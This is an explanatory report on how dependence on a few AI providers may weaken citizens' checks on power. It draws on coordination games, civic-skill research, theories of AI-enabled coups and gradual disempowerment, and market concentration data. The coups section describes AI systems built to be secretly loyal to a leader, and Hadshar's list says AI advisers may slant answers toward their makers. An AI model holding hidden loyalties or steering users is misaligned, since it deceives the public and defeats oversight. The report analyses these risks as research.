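# How dependence on a few AI providers affects citizens' checks on concentrated power

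## What citizens' checks on power are, and how AI dependence might weaken them

A check on power is anything that lets people outside a powerful body limit what that body does. Votes, lawsuits, strikes, protests and press investigations are all checks, and they work on large companies as well as on governments. Constitutions and courts formalize some of these checks, but people still have to use them. A right to sue, for example, restrains a city council only if somebody is able and willing to bring the case.

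Many people now use AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude for the reading, writing and evaluating that this work involves. The worry is that relying on a few providers (the companies that develop these models or supply access to them) will leave citizens less able to restrain the powerful, including the providers themselves. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me*, a think-tank paper on AI and American democracy, argues that habitually handing mental work to machines dulls the "skills needed to question power", and that opaque software makes it hard to tell who decided what. The website Technology and Society predicts that people who outsource decisions to AI, and talk to chatbots instead of other people, are unlikely to develop the skills for collective action. The Stimson paper cites research on how AI use affects thinking, but it offers only an argument, without data, that weaker thinking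 leads to weaker accountability.

### The four steps of a check

A hypothetical city signs a ten-year contract with a large company to run its water billing. A year later, bills have risen by a third in the eastern districts and fallen a little in the west.

Residents first have to notice that some districts pay higher rates. Each household sees only its own bill, so they have to compare bills across streets, ask the city for the contract, and find the clause on page 212 that lets the company set rates by district. Then they have to judge whether the higher rates are an abuse or pay for older pipes, which takes some understanding of how utilities set prices and what the city's purchasing rules allow.

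A resident who is sure she is right still achieves little alone. To act together, residents need a meeting, someone to chair it, a demand that everyone can sign, and a way to persuade people in the west, whose bills went down, to care. The council or the company must also stand to lose something if it refuses, such as seats at the next election, a court case, or the renewal of the contract.

If any of these steps fails, the contract stays in place, and an outsider who sees only that result cannot tell which step failed. Not every resident has to take every step, because one local reporter who reads contracts for a living can notice a problem for the whole city.

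### Weingast's coordination model

The difficulty with the western residents is an example of a general problem. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used game theory to ask why officials ever respect citizens' rights. He argued that limits on rulers have to be self-enforcing, because officials keep to them only when it is in their own interest. That depends on whether citizens can coordinate to defend their rights, and they have unequal reasons to do so because a ruler can treat some of them better than others.

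The model has a leader and two groups, A and B. The leader moves first and may leave both groups alone, wrong one of them, or wrong both. A and B then decide at the same time whether to challenge the leader. Challenging lowers a group's payoff by 1 whether or not it works, and it works only if both groups join. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to the game for use in a laboratory. Each cell below gives the payoffs to the leader, A and B, in that order.

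| Leader's move | Neither challenges | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrongs A only | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrongs B only | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Wrongs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Suppose the leader wrongs only A. He takes 6 from A, keeps 2 and passes 1 to B, and the other 3 are wasted. B is in the position of the western residents with their slightly lower bills. If A challenges the leader, B ends with 7 by joining or 9 by standing aside, so a B who cares only about her own payoff stands aside. A can predict this, and challenging alone would leave A with 1 instead of 2, so A gives in too. The leader ends with 8 instead of the 6 he would have had if he had wronged no one.

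Wronging both groups gives the leader a payoff of 12 but carries more risk. A and B then each do better by challenging if the other challenges (7 rather than 2) and by giving in if the other gives in (2 rather than 1), so each group's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the three play only once and all are self-interested, the game has three stable outcomes in pure strategies, and the leader wrongs at least one group in all three.

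Weingast's solution is to repeat the game with the same three players. Each group challenges any wrong, whoever suffers it, as long as the other group has always done the same. After a single lapse, both groups stop challenging for good, and the leader is free to wrong them both from then on. By standing aside, B now gains 2 in the current round (9 against 7) but loses 6 in every later round (2 against 8). If δ is the weight B gives to the next round relative to this one, B does better by joining A when 6δ/(1 − δ) exceeds 2, which means when δ is above 1/4. Cason and Mui report the same threshold, which is not demanding.

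But the result is more fragile than the threshold suggests. The repeated game also has a stable outcome in which the leader wrongs A in every round and nobody resists. And as Cason and Mui point out, repetition also lets the leader punish B for siding with A by making B the next victim. They tested this with 378 students in 42 sessions, using neutral labels. In nine of the eight-round games where leaders kept wronging people, B alone resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader then targeted B.

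Letting A and B communicate helped. In some sessions, each could send the other one private, non-binding signal of what they meant to do. In the version of the game with no fixed end, leaders wronged someone in 87.9 percent of rounds without signals and 53.2 percent with them. B's signal mattered most. When only the victim signalled resistance, joint resistance followed in 7 of 263 cases; when both players did, it followed in 91 of 140. Communication also helped in later experiments. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when players could write freely instead of using a more restrictive format. In a companion study, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a group made each player's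 decisions, and communication again helped to deter leaders.

These games are small, and two students at terminals are a limited stand-in for the eastern and western districts of a city. But the games show that the model assumes everyone sees at once what the leader has done and agrees on which moves are wrong. Outside the laboratory, people have to find out what the leader has done and reach that agreement themselves.

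For information to be shared in this sense, each resident must know about page 212, and easterners must also expect westerners to know and to act. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law*, describe common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. In their case, a government orders administrators to violate rights, and a well-publicised human rights law can shape what each official expects the others to do. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to citizens. A front-page story creates common knowledge in a way that even a thousand private conversations with neighbours or a chatbot do not.

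Shared standards matter because groups that disagree about what counts as a breach will not respond to the same events. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that when ordinary people punish breaches by withdrawing cooperation or damaging a reputation, they need a common, stable, open and clear scheme for what is punishable. A constitution can help provide one. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution must, among other things, create focal points, which are conspicuous lines that help citizens coordinate when an official crosses one.

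### Civic skill and where people learn it

In the game, everyone who makes a challenge gives up the same amount, 1. In the city, how hard a challenge is depends a good deal on what a person can do. A resident who has chaired meetings and written to officials before would lose some evenings to a campaign against the water contract, while a resident who has done neither may not be able to run one.

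The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady called abilities of this kind civic skills in *Voice and Equality* (1995), their book on political participation in the United States. Civic skills are practised abilities that people use in public life, such as reading an official document, arguing a case, running a meeting or organising others. They found that people learn these skills in jobs, associations and churches, so much of the practice has no political purpose. A parish treasurer who presents the accounts every spring, for example, gains experience that is useful at a council hearing.

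This finding suggests that nonpolitical uses of AI may matter too. People who have an assistant draft their office memos and plan their club's annual meeting could get less practice in skills they would later use in politics, even if they never ask it a political question. But AI could also help people gain those skills. Someone who would never have agreed to chair a meeting may do so with an AI-written agenda, and learn from the experience.

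### The worry as a chain

The worry is that a few firms supply most of the AI that people use, people come to depend on it, they lose skills or its answers steer them, and their checks on power then weaken. Any of these steps might not happen.

Concentrated supply would stop being a concern if users could choose among many providers of similar quality. Open-weight models might have the same effect, since their developers publish the trained parameters and others can run them independently. These models would only need to be good enough for the civic task, and summarising a water contract presumably does not require the best system available.

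People depend on an AI provider when it would be very hard to stop using it or switch to another, however often they use it. A resident who has a model summarise council papers every week does not depend on it if she could read them herself or move to a rival service in ten minutes. She would depend on it if, say, her campaign's records sat in one provider's system and no one else remembered how to file a records request. Heavy use need not lead to dependence where switching is easy or where older sources of help, such as a union office or a law clinic, survive. Organisations can also be dependent when individuals are not. If the only local newspaper cannot produce an edition without one provider, the city depends on that provider even if no single reader does.

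Skill loss includes both forgetting a skill and never learning it. It does not happen where people keep practising, or where the tool teaches them as it helps. The Stimson Center paper acknowledges that people once feared calculators would undermine mathematical skill and that these fears proved unfounded. It argues, however, that AI, unlike a calculator, substitutes for reasoning and judgement. That difference is a fair reason to doubt the comparison, but it does not show that the loss will happen.

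Steering is a systematic influence of AI answers on what users believe or choose, whether or not anyone intended it. Users who check or discount the answers avoid it. Across a population, the effects may cancel out if different models lean in different directions.

The steps in this chain can happen independently. People could become just as unpractised at reading contracts if they relied on a thousand small providers instead of a few large ones. Steering can happen without skill loss or dependence, since a resident who is able to read the contract but trusts a summary that leaves out page 212 will still miss the clause. Concentration matters mainly because one provider's slant reaches everybody at once, and because one provider can change or withdraw a tool that a whole city uses.

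Even a common slant could help or hurt coordination. If one model gives east and west the same account of the rate clause, it might supply the shared standard that Weingast's groups lack. If it instead gives each side the account that side prefers, the two will judge the clause differently without knowing why.

Checks may hold up even if many people lose a skill. A city needs some residents who can read a contract, but perhaps very few, and AI may read contracts for the rest. Checks may also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. The Stimson Center paper cites researchers at Stanford, Dartmouth and the University of Pennsylvania who found that American voters fail to punish anti-democratic conduct at the polls even when they oppose it. If checks weakened as AI spread, that alone would not show that AI was responsible.

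### Loss of skill, loss of power

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if the skill was integral to perceiving, valuing or acting in this sense. In the paper's example, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver has lost a skill but no power. Perceiving, valuing and acting correspond closely to the first three steps of a check, which are noticing, judging and acting.

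People can also fail to act on their values without losing any ability. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest, has no time, and asks an AI model to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and is submitted anyway, she has failed to act on her values, but a test of her unaided skill would not detect the failure. Deferring to someone else is not necessarily a loss, either. A resident who relies on a trusted engineer to assess the pipes may judge the contract better as a result.

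The GPS example assumes that the navigator has no quarrel with whoever runs the satellites, which is a less safe assumption in politics. Citizens may want to check a provider, or a government that has influence over one, and then the body they want to check partly controls the tool that replaced their skill. If the water company also supplied the assistant that residents use to read its contract, few of them would say that they had lost a skill but no power.

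Citizens' capacity consists of noticing, judging and acting together. The fourth step needs leverage, meaning things the powerful need and citizens can withhold: labour, taxes, votes and military service. According to Desierto and Koyama (2026), the threat of being deposed or replaced keeps a ruler in check. Citizens need leverage to make that threat credible.

In the payoff table, capacity determines whether A and B both challenge the leader, and leverage is how much he loses when they do. Joint resistance leaves him with 0. Suppose he needed the two groups less, so that joint resistance left him with 7. He would then do better by wronging people and facing joint resistance than by leaving them alone for 6, however well A and B coordinated. Loss of civic skill threatens capacity, while machines that replace workers or soldiers threaten leverage. Capacity and leverage can move in opposite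 directions. For example, an AI model might help the eastern residents get through the contract in an afternoon, while the company, having automated its billing office, no longer has any clerks who could strike.

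## Theories of how AI could concentrate power

Most theories of how AI could concentrate power are about citizens' leverage. In these theories, AI takes over work that citizens could otherwise refuse to do, so whoever controls the AI no longer has to bargain with them. Fewer theories are about citizens' capacity to check power, which a loss of civic skill would reduce. All of these theories are arguments about the future based on premises, analogies and invented scenarios, and none includes a measurement of the loss it predicts.

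### Hadshar's three routes

Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought gives the broadest account in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. She uses the term to mean that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

She starts with the number of people large projects need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run today. Leaders have to convince all these workers that the project is at least acceptable. If AI could do most of the work, a small group could run such projects without them. More income would go to the owners of capital and less to workers, and a developer whose AI could improve itself might pull far ahead of its rivals.

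Experts are very unsure about the automation premise. In a survey that Hadshar cites, top AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but even odds that all human occupations would be automated by 2116. Hadshar responds that AI could take over a large share of work long before it takes over all of it.

Hadshar then describes three routes to concentrated power. In a power grab, people use AI to seize an existing institution, such as a government. Economic forces could make a company or a country so rich that it can easily influence or bypass institutions. Epistemic interference is anything that erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. She worries most about combinations of these routes. For example, a group that seized a government could control what people hear, and a confused public would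 find it harder to stop the next seizure.

Hadshar also sorts checks into formal checks, checks on hard power and soft checks. Formal checks include laws and elections. Checks on hard power exist because many people hold capital, command force or can earn money. Soft checks include access to information and the tendency of truth to be more convincing than lies. In the city with the water contract, a lawsuit is a formal check, a strike by the billing clerks is a check on hard power, and a reporter's story is a soft check. Losing one weakens the others, since voters can hardly punish a council for a contract clause they never heard about.

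Power grabs and economic forces take away leverage. Epistemic interference takes away capacity, and it is the route closest to the worry about AI providers. Hadshar suggests four ways it could happen:

- Companies and governments may hide what they are doing with AI.
- Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow.
- AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, because of deliberate training or because nobody thought about the problem.
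- Powerful people may use AI to lobby or manipulate individual decision makers.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar added that some narrow groups are probably more important checks than the public as a whole. She would ask how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. If she is right, a slanted AI tool in a few newsrooms could do more harm than the same tool in many homes.

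Hadshar says epistemic interference is the least studied of the routes she lists. She says her list may leave out important factors and include some that turn out not to be problems, and she doubts that interference alone would lead to extreme concentration of power. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, cited research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to fool than one might expect. Hadshar replied that she expects people to rely on AI as an intermediary in future. This is a forecast about habits and does not refute the finding about persuasion. Experiments on biased AI advisers provide more direct evidence about persuasion.

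### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published a report on power grabs, which Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can limit a ruler by refusing to cooperate.
2. AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields could replace many of these people.
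3. Leaders could have such AI built to obey them personally, either openly or in secret, or could keep the most capable systems for themselves.
4. A small group could therefore seize power and hold it without wide support, even in an established democracy.

In this argument, citizens lose leverage because strikes and civil disobedience fail when the new rulers can replace the strikers and, eventually, their own supporters. Detecting an AI system's secret loyalty depends on the specialists who test AI systems for governments, not on whether ordinary residents can read a contract. According to Forethought, these specialists could struggle if a developer were far ahead of the bodies overseeing it.

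The argument depends on governments adopting AI quickly or carelessly. Qureshi objected that armed forces buy new technology slowly, because existing suppliers resist and people distrust what they do not understand. Hadshar said this made her more worried, since a military that has adopted little AI has had no practice in vetting it and might then adopt a lot at once. She gave the Manhattan Project, which took four or five years, as an example of speed under pressure. It shows that armed forces can move fast in a world war, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are to do so with AI. Hadshar considers power grabs less central than Davidson does, and puts more weight on wealth and information.

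### The intelligence curse

A government might also neglect its people without anyone seizing power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue this by analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. In their account, states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that did most work better and more cheaply would bring in revenue without those people. If powerful organisations follow their incentives, they will then stop paying for schools, wages and welfare, and people without an income will be unable to force them to continue.

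Some economists and commentators expect certain jobs to survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well keep preferring human teachers, but a state that no longer needs skilled workers loses its reason to fund the schools. In a version of the argument he posted on Substack, Drago expects the outcome to become fixed within one to five years of such AI becoming widely available.

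In this theory, citizens lose leverage first, and any loss of skill follows. The state no longer needs educated workers, so schools get worse and people learn less. People who worry about AI dependence expect the opposite order, with the loss of skill coming first.

The weakest premise is that governments will follow their financial incentives. Drago and Laine acknowledge that strong institutions can share resource wealth, as Norway's did. They also accept that fear of revolt has led some autocrats to build welfare states, although they expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that fear. Oil states differ so much that testing the analogy with them requires statistics.

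Qureshi's simpler objection was that retired and unemployed people can vote, and that democracies broadly represent their interests even though these people produce little. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but said that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and that AI-written content could quickly change what people believe, including who they think deserves a vote. Qureshi's objection describes something that already happens, but no democracy has yet had an electorate whose labour it could do without. Pensioners vote alongside millions of people who work, pay taxes and can strike.

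### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from the state to the economy and culture. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
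3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

AI could concentrate power without anyone planning it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its rivals are replacing theirs. It then spends some of the extra profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion in favour of automation, which allows it to automate further and earn more.

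Policies meant to reduce AI's harms can also give the state more power over citizens. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens. Regulating harmful AI content similarly gives the state more control over what citizens see.

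Kulveit and colleagues illustrate how much the economy depends on people by noting that workers have received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. A sceptic could use the same figure to doubt that AI will reduce the workers' share, since it didn't collapse with electrification or the computer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work.

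Citizens mostly lose leverage in this account, but they also lose some capacity. If officials use AI to draft and apply rules, government may become too complicated for citizens to understand or criticise, and anyone reviewing an AI decision may need another AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms that expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it before AI can do the job. Fewer people then have the skill, which gives employers more reason to turn to AI, so the loss of skill contributes to the loss of leverage.

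Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, but the worry about citizens' checks doesn't depend on that claim, because a permanent fall in what voters and workers can demand would be serious enough. It is also hard to say how far the process has gone. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, but acknowledge that many social systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people.

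### Capacity dissolution

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still need to learn if AI could carry out every task flawlessly once someone had set the goal. This hypothetical AI makes no factual errors and has no biases, but it has no authority to decide which goals are worth pursuing or who must answer for the results.

He argues that people need to be able to set goals, give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise a system, and take part in shared practices. Capacity dissolution is the loss of the learning and practice that people need to keep delegated work accountable in these ways. People still get essays, reports and decisions, perhaps better ones than before, but fewer people can explain, challenge or repair them.

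Yao draws an analogy with representative democracy. Citizens who hand lawmaking to representatives still govern themselves as long as enough of them can understand, criticise, replace and organise around those representatives. Journalism, education, opposition parties, courts and associations help citizens keep these abilities. A country whose citizens had lost them would be a democracy only in name, even if it still held elections.

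Yao then describes how AI could weaken such abilities. Institutions have long treated a good essay or policy memo as a sign that its author understands the subject, but AI can now produce one for someone who doesn't. Because the documents look good, the institution delegates more of the work to AI, and people lose a chance to practise each time. The problem appears only when somebody has to defend or challenge a decision, and by then the people who should do it may never have learned how.

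A city council that used AI to write its rate schedules might publish clearer ones than before and keep its appeals office open. But if no councillor could explain why the eastern districts paid more, and no resident had ever argued an appeal, the office would do little to restrain anyone.

Yao distinguishes this from ordinary deskilling. Like Sharma and colleagues, he accepts that a person can lose a skill without losing power, but he adds that specialists can keep their skills while everyone else loses the ability to question them. He does not expect every citizen to master every technical detail, but he thinks a few experts are too few if the people affected have no usable way to get reasons or a remedy. This limits what a single reporter who reads contracts can do for a city. She can notice the clause on page 212, but residents still have to understand her story well enough to decide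 what to demand.

Yao accepts that AI could also build the abilities he wants to protect. He calls a tutor that asks a learner to explain her reasoning before it helps a "scaffold", whereas a tool that completes the work for her replaces the practice. He is also wary of preserving old routines for their own sake, since many of them wasted people's time or shut them out.

Yao's argument is conceptual, and its main worked example is student assessment. Yao offers no measurements to support the empirical claim that successful delegation removes practice. People might practise elsewhere, or use the time they save to attend council meetings they used to miss.

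### Why power might stay distributed

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known opposing case. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools that people could control. A review in Jotwell explains that they separate the invention of a technology from innovation, which turns it into useful products, and from diffusion, the social process by which people and organisations adopt it. For example, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

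Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, the adoption of AI trails technical capability by decades, because organisations take time to change and regulators set limits. Armies, courts and tax offices are such fields. If they are right, a more capable model will not suddenly give a ruler an automated army or end a treasury's dependence on taxing wages. Voters, unions and judges would have decades to respond while the state still needed people.

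"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists concentrated power among large-scale risks, along with the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding, and argues that these risks matter more if AI is a normal technology. In slides on the same subject, Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. People who fear a takeover could therefore help to create the concentration they want to prevent. Forethought shares some of this concern and advises governments against a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

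Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), criticise writers who treat advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions. The criticism applies to some of the theories above, which tend to describe the AI in more detail than the legislatures, courts and agencies it is supposed to overpower.

The essay's critics mostly dispute that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still end up unlike any before it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Narayanan seems to accept that AI will automate many kinds of mental work, and asks what will be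 left for human brains to do. If that reading is right, the loss of leverage could still happen under the normal technology view, but later.

Hadshar supplies several further reasons why power might stay distributed:

- AI may never become good enough at persuasion or AI research to transform politics.
- AI that improves AI may produce only modest gains, so that no developer keeps a large lead.
- Existing laws and regulators may be able to share out the gains and prevent misuse.
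- People who doubt that AI will reliably do as it is told may deploy less of it, and someone planning a power grab may fear that the AI will turn on him.

She also mentions competition. If many companies sell similar models, ordinary people get steadily better tools and no small group has the best ones to itself. That would make a coup harder and reduce the reach of any one provider's slant. Competition does much less to protect people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and states replace people because they are competing. A city clerk who loses her job to cheap AI cannot strike, however many suppliers the city could choose from.

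The most reassuring argument on Hadshar's list is that institutions will defend themselves against extreme concentration of power. Almost everyone stands to lose from it, including most of the people who are powerful now, and voters, civil society and the press already have ways to resist. When Qureshi pressed this point, Hadshar answered that events could move too fast for institutions to respond, or that people might not understand them in time. She added that some companies and countries already seek dominance in AI, even though the race may leave them worse off. In her article, she writes that people will fight to keep their power only if they can tell what is going on.

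### Which theories need people to lose skills

The coup argument, the intelligence curse and Hadshar's economic route do not depend on citizens losing skills. Even if every adult in the city could read the water contract and run a campaign, a ruler with an obedient automated army could ignore them, and a government that lived on AI revenue would have little financial reason to serve them. The main argument of Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on a loss of skill either, although anticipatory disinvestment would speed up the process it describes.

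Epistemic interference requires people to lose capacity, but they could lose it while keeping all their skills. A resident who reads contracts well enough to catch a misleading summary still cannot read a contract that the company keeps secret, or keep up with a thousand new contracts a week.

Capacity dissolution is the exception because it requires people to lose, or never acquire, the judgement they need to question AI's work, though specialists may keep their skills.

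Skill may still affect whether people prevent the other outcomes while they can. Hadshar thinks that human labour could become more valuable for a time, because manual work is harder to automate than office work, and that people could use this period to strengthen their institutions. For example, the water company's pipe fitters might win the public a say over its billing software by threatening to strike. They would have to act while the company still needed them, and at least one of them would have to know what to ask for.

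## How concentrated AI supply is and how hard providers are to leave

One provider's slant can reach a whole city only if most residents use that provider, and they can escape it if leaving is easy. Market data shows how concentrated AI supply is, though this differs a good deal between software developers and the general public. There is less evidence on how hard it is to leave a provider.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

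Competition authorities commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market. A market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent scores 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms more weight. If the largest firm in this example bought the smallest, the index would rise to 3,800.

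Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 3,000 corresponds to about 3.3 firms. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800, which corresponds to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

A high score does not prove that firms are abusing their position, since a company may have won its share with a better product. The score also depends on how one defines the market, which matters a lot for AI.

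### Concentration from chips to chatbots

In *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), Akimitsu calculated the concentration index for each layer of the industry, from the minerals in chips to the finished models. He found that concentration is modest in the layers that get the most public attention, with model usage scoring near 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. It is severe in the layers that get the least attention. Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory chips into a working AI processor, scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Leading-edge lithography scored 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu gives no index for the AI processors themselves, but one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, and that share alone contributes about 7,400 points.

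The figure for model usage comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19 percent of usage on 20 July 2026, and every other provider had less than 16 percent. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one platform. The platform is also unusual because its customers have chosen a service that makes switching between providers easy.

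People who use chatbots in a browser are much less evenly spread across providers. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb that, in October 2026, ChatGPT received 56.6 percent of visits to the seven largest chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 percent. The squares of these three shares add up to about 3,950, and the other four chatbots can add at most about 50. The total is more than twice the US threshold and about the same as for a market of 2.5 equal firms. Akimitsu's claim that AI is only modestly concentrated at the users' end therefore fits developers on OpenRouter but not the general public.

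The table puts these layers in order. The scores for chatbots and AI processors come from squaring the published shares, so they are minimums.

| Layer | Index | Equal firms | What the shares count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on OpenRouter | 1,149 | 8.7 | Usage on one day, July 2026 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Revenue, 2025 |
| Consumer chatbots | about 3,950 | 2.5 | Web visits, October 2026 |
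| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market shares of three suppliers, 2025 |
| AI processors | at least 7,400 | 1.4 at most | The leading firm's share, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | TSMC's share, 2025 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 | ASML as sole maker |

Web visits are an imperfect measure of chatbot use. As The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* points out, they leave out phone and desktop apps and the software that companies build on the same models. App data gives a somewhat different ranking. According to Fortune (2026), the analytics firm Apptopia put the app market share of Gemini at 25.2 percent and of Elon Musk's Grok at 15.2 percent. Grok had only 3.4 percent of web visits in a Similarweb breakdown from around the same time.

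That breakdown, in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*, also shows that the market has become less concentrated. ChatGPT's share fell from 77.4 to 56.7 percent in a year, while Gemini's rose from 6 to 25.5 percent. The index fell from about 6,000 to about 3,900. ChatGPT's share has since stopped falling. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* put it at roughly 53 percent in May, a few points below the October figure.

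Chip suppliers such as TSMC and ASML can't slant a chatbot's summary of a water contract. The risk of users being steered depends more on the share of people who use the same chatbot. But rival chatbots may all need the same chips, so a failure or an export ban high in the supply chain could affect all of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes a similar point about cloud companies and app stores, that several available models can all depend on one supplier.

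Citizens who want to check a government also have reason to care where AI providers are based. Akimitsu found that the concentration index for leading models, grouped by their developers' country, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, because the United States and China produce nearly all of them. Users who can choose among a dozen companies may therefore find that all of them are based in those two countries. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released through July.

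### A map of business ties

Market shares do not show which companies rely on one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of chips or models, from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Among the 3,677 firms in the company-to-company part of the network, the best-connected tenth held 80 percent of the recorded ties.

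That tenth is still nearly 370 companies. The network scores only about 200 on the usual concentration scale, equivalent to 51 firms with equal shares. Computing hardware (540) and models (360) score higher. These scores are not comparable with Akimitsu's because Cen and colleagues count relationships rather than revenue, so a multibillion-dollar chip order can count for no more than a small partnership. They expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

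The method may also exaggerate the importance of famous companies, because the search started from 36 large model developers and covered mostly English-language pages. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The top tenth's share of ties has risen, but so has the equivalent number of equal firms, which means the concentration index has fallen. Both trends could occur if the number of small companies grew around a highly connected core.

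The map shows governments mainly as customers. US federal agencies and the US military are among the actors furthest downstream, so public bodies that might regulate AI companies also buy from them.

### Invest, then harvest

A provider with a large market share has limited power if its users can easily leave. Switching costs are the burdens a customer takes on by changing supplier, including expense, time, lost data and retraining.

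Suppose a residents' association pays $10 a month for an AI assistant, which is what it costs the provider to run. Moving the association's files and retraining its volunteers would take work worth $60. If rivals charge $10, the provider can charge almost $15 a month for a year, and leaving still wouldn't save the association anything that year. Providers therefore compete hard for new customers with free trials or prices below cost, and recover the money by raising prices later. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls this pattern "invest then harvest" and credits it to a 1988 paper by the economists Farrell and Shapiro.

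A provider could also take advantage of locked-in customers without raising its price, by showing more advertising, letting quality slip or favouring its own interests in its answers. If getting rid of that slant is worth less than $60 to the association, it will stay even after noticing it.

An organisation that cannot easily leave its AI vendor may not notice harm from the system, according to Burnat and Davidson's model. In the model, an organisation decides how much to spend on monitoring an AI system it has bought. If it finds evidence of harm, it can recover a fraction δ/(1 + s) of its loss, where s is the switching cost and δ is the fraction it could recover if switching were free. With δ at 1, it recovers half its loss when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. A higher switching cost makes evidence less valuable to the organisation, so it looks for less of it. The vendor is then less likely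 to be caught and spends less on preventing harm. In their worked example, raising s from 1 to 9 cuts monitoring from 0.10 to 0.03 and raises the probability of harm from 27 to 37 percent.

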